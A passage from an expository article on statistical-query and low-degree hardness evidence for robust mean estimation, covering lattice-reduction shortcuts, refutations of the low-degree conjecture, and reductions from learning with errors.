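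The method extends to sums of integer multiples of k known real numbers, and hence to any A supported on k points. For Gaussian mixtures, it works if the layers are exponentially thin, on the order of 2^(−d), which is about 10⁻³⁰ in 100 dimensions. The algorithm fails on layers of ordinary thickness.

### Why noise rules out these shortcuts for the mean

Lattice reduction requires the coordinates v·xᵢ to lie close to a small set of values. It does not help with the mean, because the distribution A used there spreads its mass almost exactly as a Gaussian does.

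An algorithm for robust mean estimation could not rely on other exact features of A either, such as the small jumps in its density at the ends of the interval, because an adversary can blur them away. Replacing every sample x with √(1−ρ)·x + √ρ·g, where g is a fresh draw from N(0, I), turns P_v into the hidden-direction distribution for a blurred version of A. As with the blurred points in the Gaussian mixtures, the new A still matches m moments. It also lies within ε of N(√(1−ρ)·δ, 1) in total variation distance, because applying the same random operation to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them.

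The blurred data are therefore still a permitted corruption of a Gaussian, with a slightly smaller mean. For ρ = 0.1, the hidden shift falls by only 5 per cent. Any algorithm that beats the barrier by more than this must tolerate a constant amount of noise in every coordinate, which Gaussian elimination and lattice reduction cannot do. This argument rules out fragile algorithms, but not noise-tolerant algorithms outside the SQ model.

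### Counterexamples to low-degree predictions

For several years, there was a precise conjecture that no such algorithm exists for a large class of problems. Samuel Hopkins proposed in 2018 that if low-degree polynomials fail on a sufficiently symmetric problem, then every efficient algorithm fails once we add noise. Diakonikolas and Kane pointed out that lattice reduction fails on the noisy problem, so it did not contradict this low-degree conjecture.

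The conjecture has since proved false. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version for algorithms that may take slightly more than polynomial time. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then refuted the standard version. In Mao's examples, the reference distribution is uniform and the planted distribution is unchanged by permutations. Low-degree polynomials have exactly zero advantage up to a high degree, but an efficient algorithm can tell the two distributions apart even after independent noise is added.

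The 2025 paper identifies error-correcting codes as a natural source of such examples. In a code with large dual distance, any small group of positions in a random codeword is distributed like independent coin tosses. A low-degree polynomial therefore has the same average on codewords as on random strings, because each of its terms involves few positions. If the code also has a fast list decoder, an algorithm can recognise a codeword even after noise has changed many of its positions.

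Noisy k-XOR is a related example. Its data are equations modulo 2, each with k unknowns, and some of the equations are wrong. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) constructs instances that a polynomial-time algorithm solves, although low-degree predictions suggest they take exponential time. These instances lack the symmetry that Hopkins's conjecture assumes, but they show that noise tolerance alone does not make the predictions reliable.

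Spectral methods can also do better than low-degree polynomials. Wein's survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) describes a problem in which the largest eigenvalue of a matrix reveals the signal despite noise, while low-degree tests fail. The reference distribution in that problem, unlike N(0, I), does not have independent coordinates. Wein also notes that polynomials perform badly when the data have infinite moments, but the A for the mean has Gaussian tails.

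These results weaken the general inference from "low-degree polynomials fail" to "the problem is hard", but they don't provide an algorithm for estimating the mean. Codes and specially chosen equations contain a lot of planted structure that a decoder can use, while P_v contains one random direction and is pure Gaussian noise in all others. Mao concludes that a correct general conjecture would need an additional condition. Such a condition might separate the two kinds of problem, but nobody has yet stated one that covers robust mean estimation.

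In a survey, Wein discusses a problem where a cleverer algorithm beats the low-degree threshold. He calls that threshold "robust" and argues that it can be more meaningful than the true computational threshold. This argument fits robust mean estimation well, since the task requires tolerating corrupted data.

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* expresses doubt that any single tractable criterion captures all efficient algorithms. It suggests that decades of failed attempts to find a better algorithm may be as good as any other evidence of hardness. That evidence is weaker for robustly estimating the mean, because the first polynomial-time algorithms with dimension-free error appeared only in 2016.

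### Reductions and cryptographic assumptions

A reduction from a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard would apply to every type of efficient algorithm. For mixtures of Gaussians, there are such reductions from learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations modulo an integer when every equation has a small random error. Many encryption schemes rely on the hardness of LWE. If LWE takes close to exponential time, then no polynomial-time algorithm learns parallel pancakes in general, which supports the SQ bound for that problem with evidence from outside the SQ model.

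The reductions require A to be essentially a mixture of Gaussians. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) report that no such reduction is known for other choices of A, and that LWE may be the wrong starting point for those choices. SQ and low-degree bounds were the only earlier evidence of hardness for some applications, including robust mean estimation. Diakonikolas and Kane mention reductions from variants of planted clique for some related problems, but these do not cover the missing cases.

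The difficulty may come from how the A for the mean differs from the mixture A. Mixtures of thin layers resemble LWE because the coordinate along v is one of a set of regularly spaced values plus a small error. The A for the mean has no such spacing. A reduction would have to turn the equations of a hard problem into data whose distribution along v differs from a Gaussian's by a tiny, smooth polynomial.

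The SQ bound itself does not depend on LWE, the Exponential Time Hypothesis or any other assumption that a particular problem is hard.
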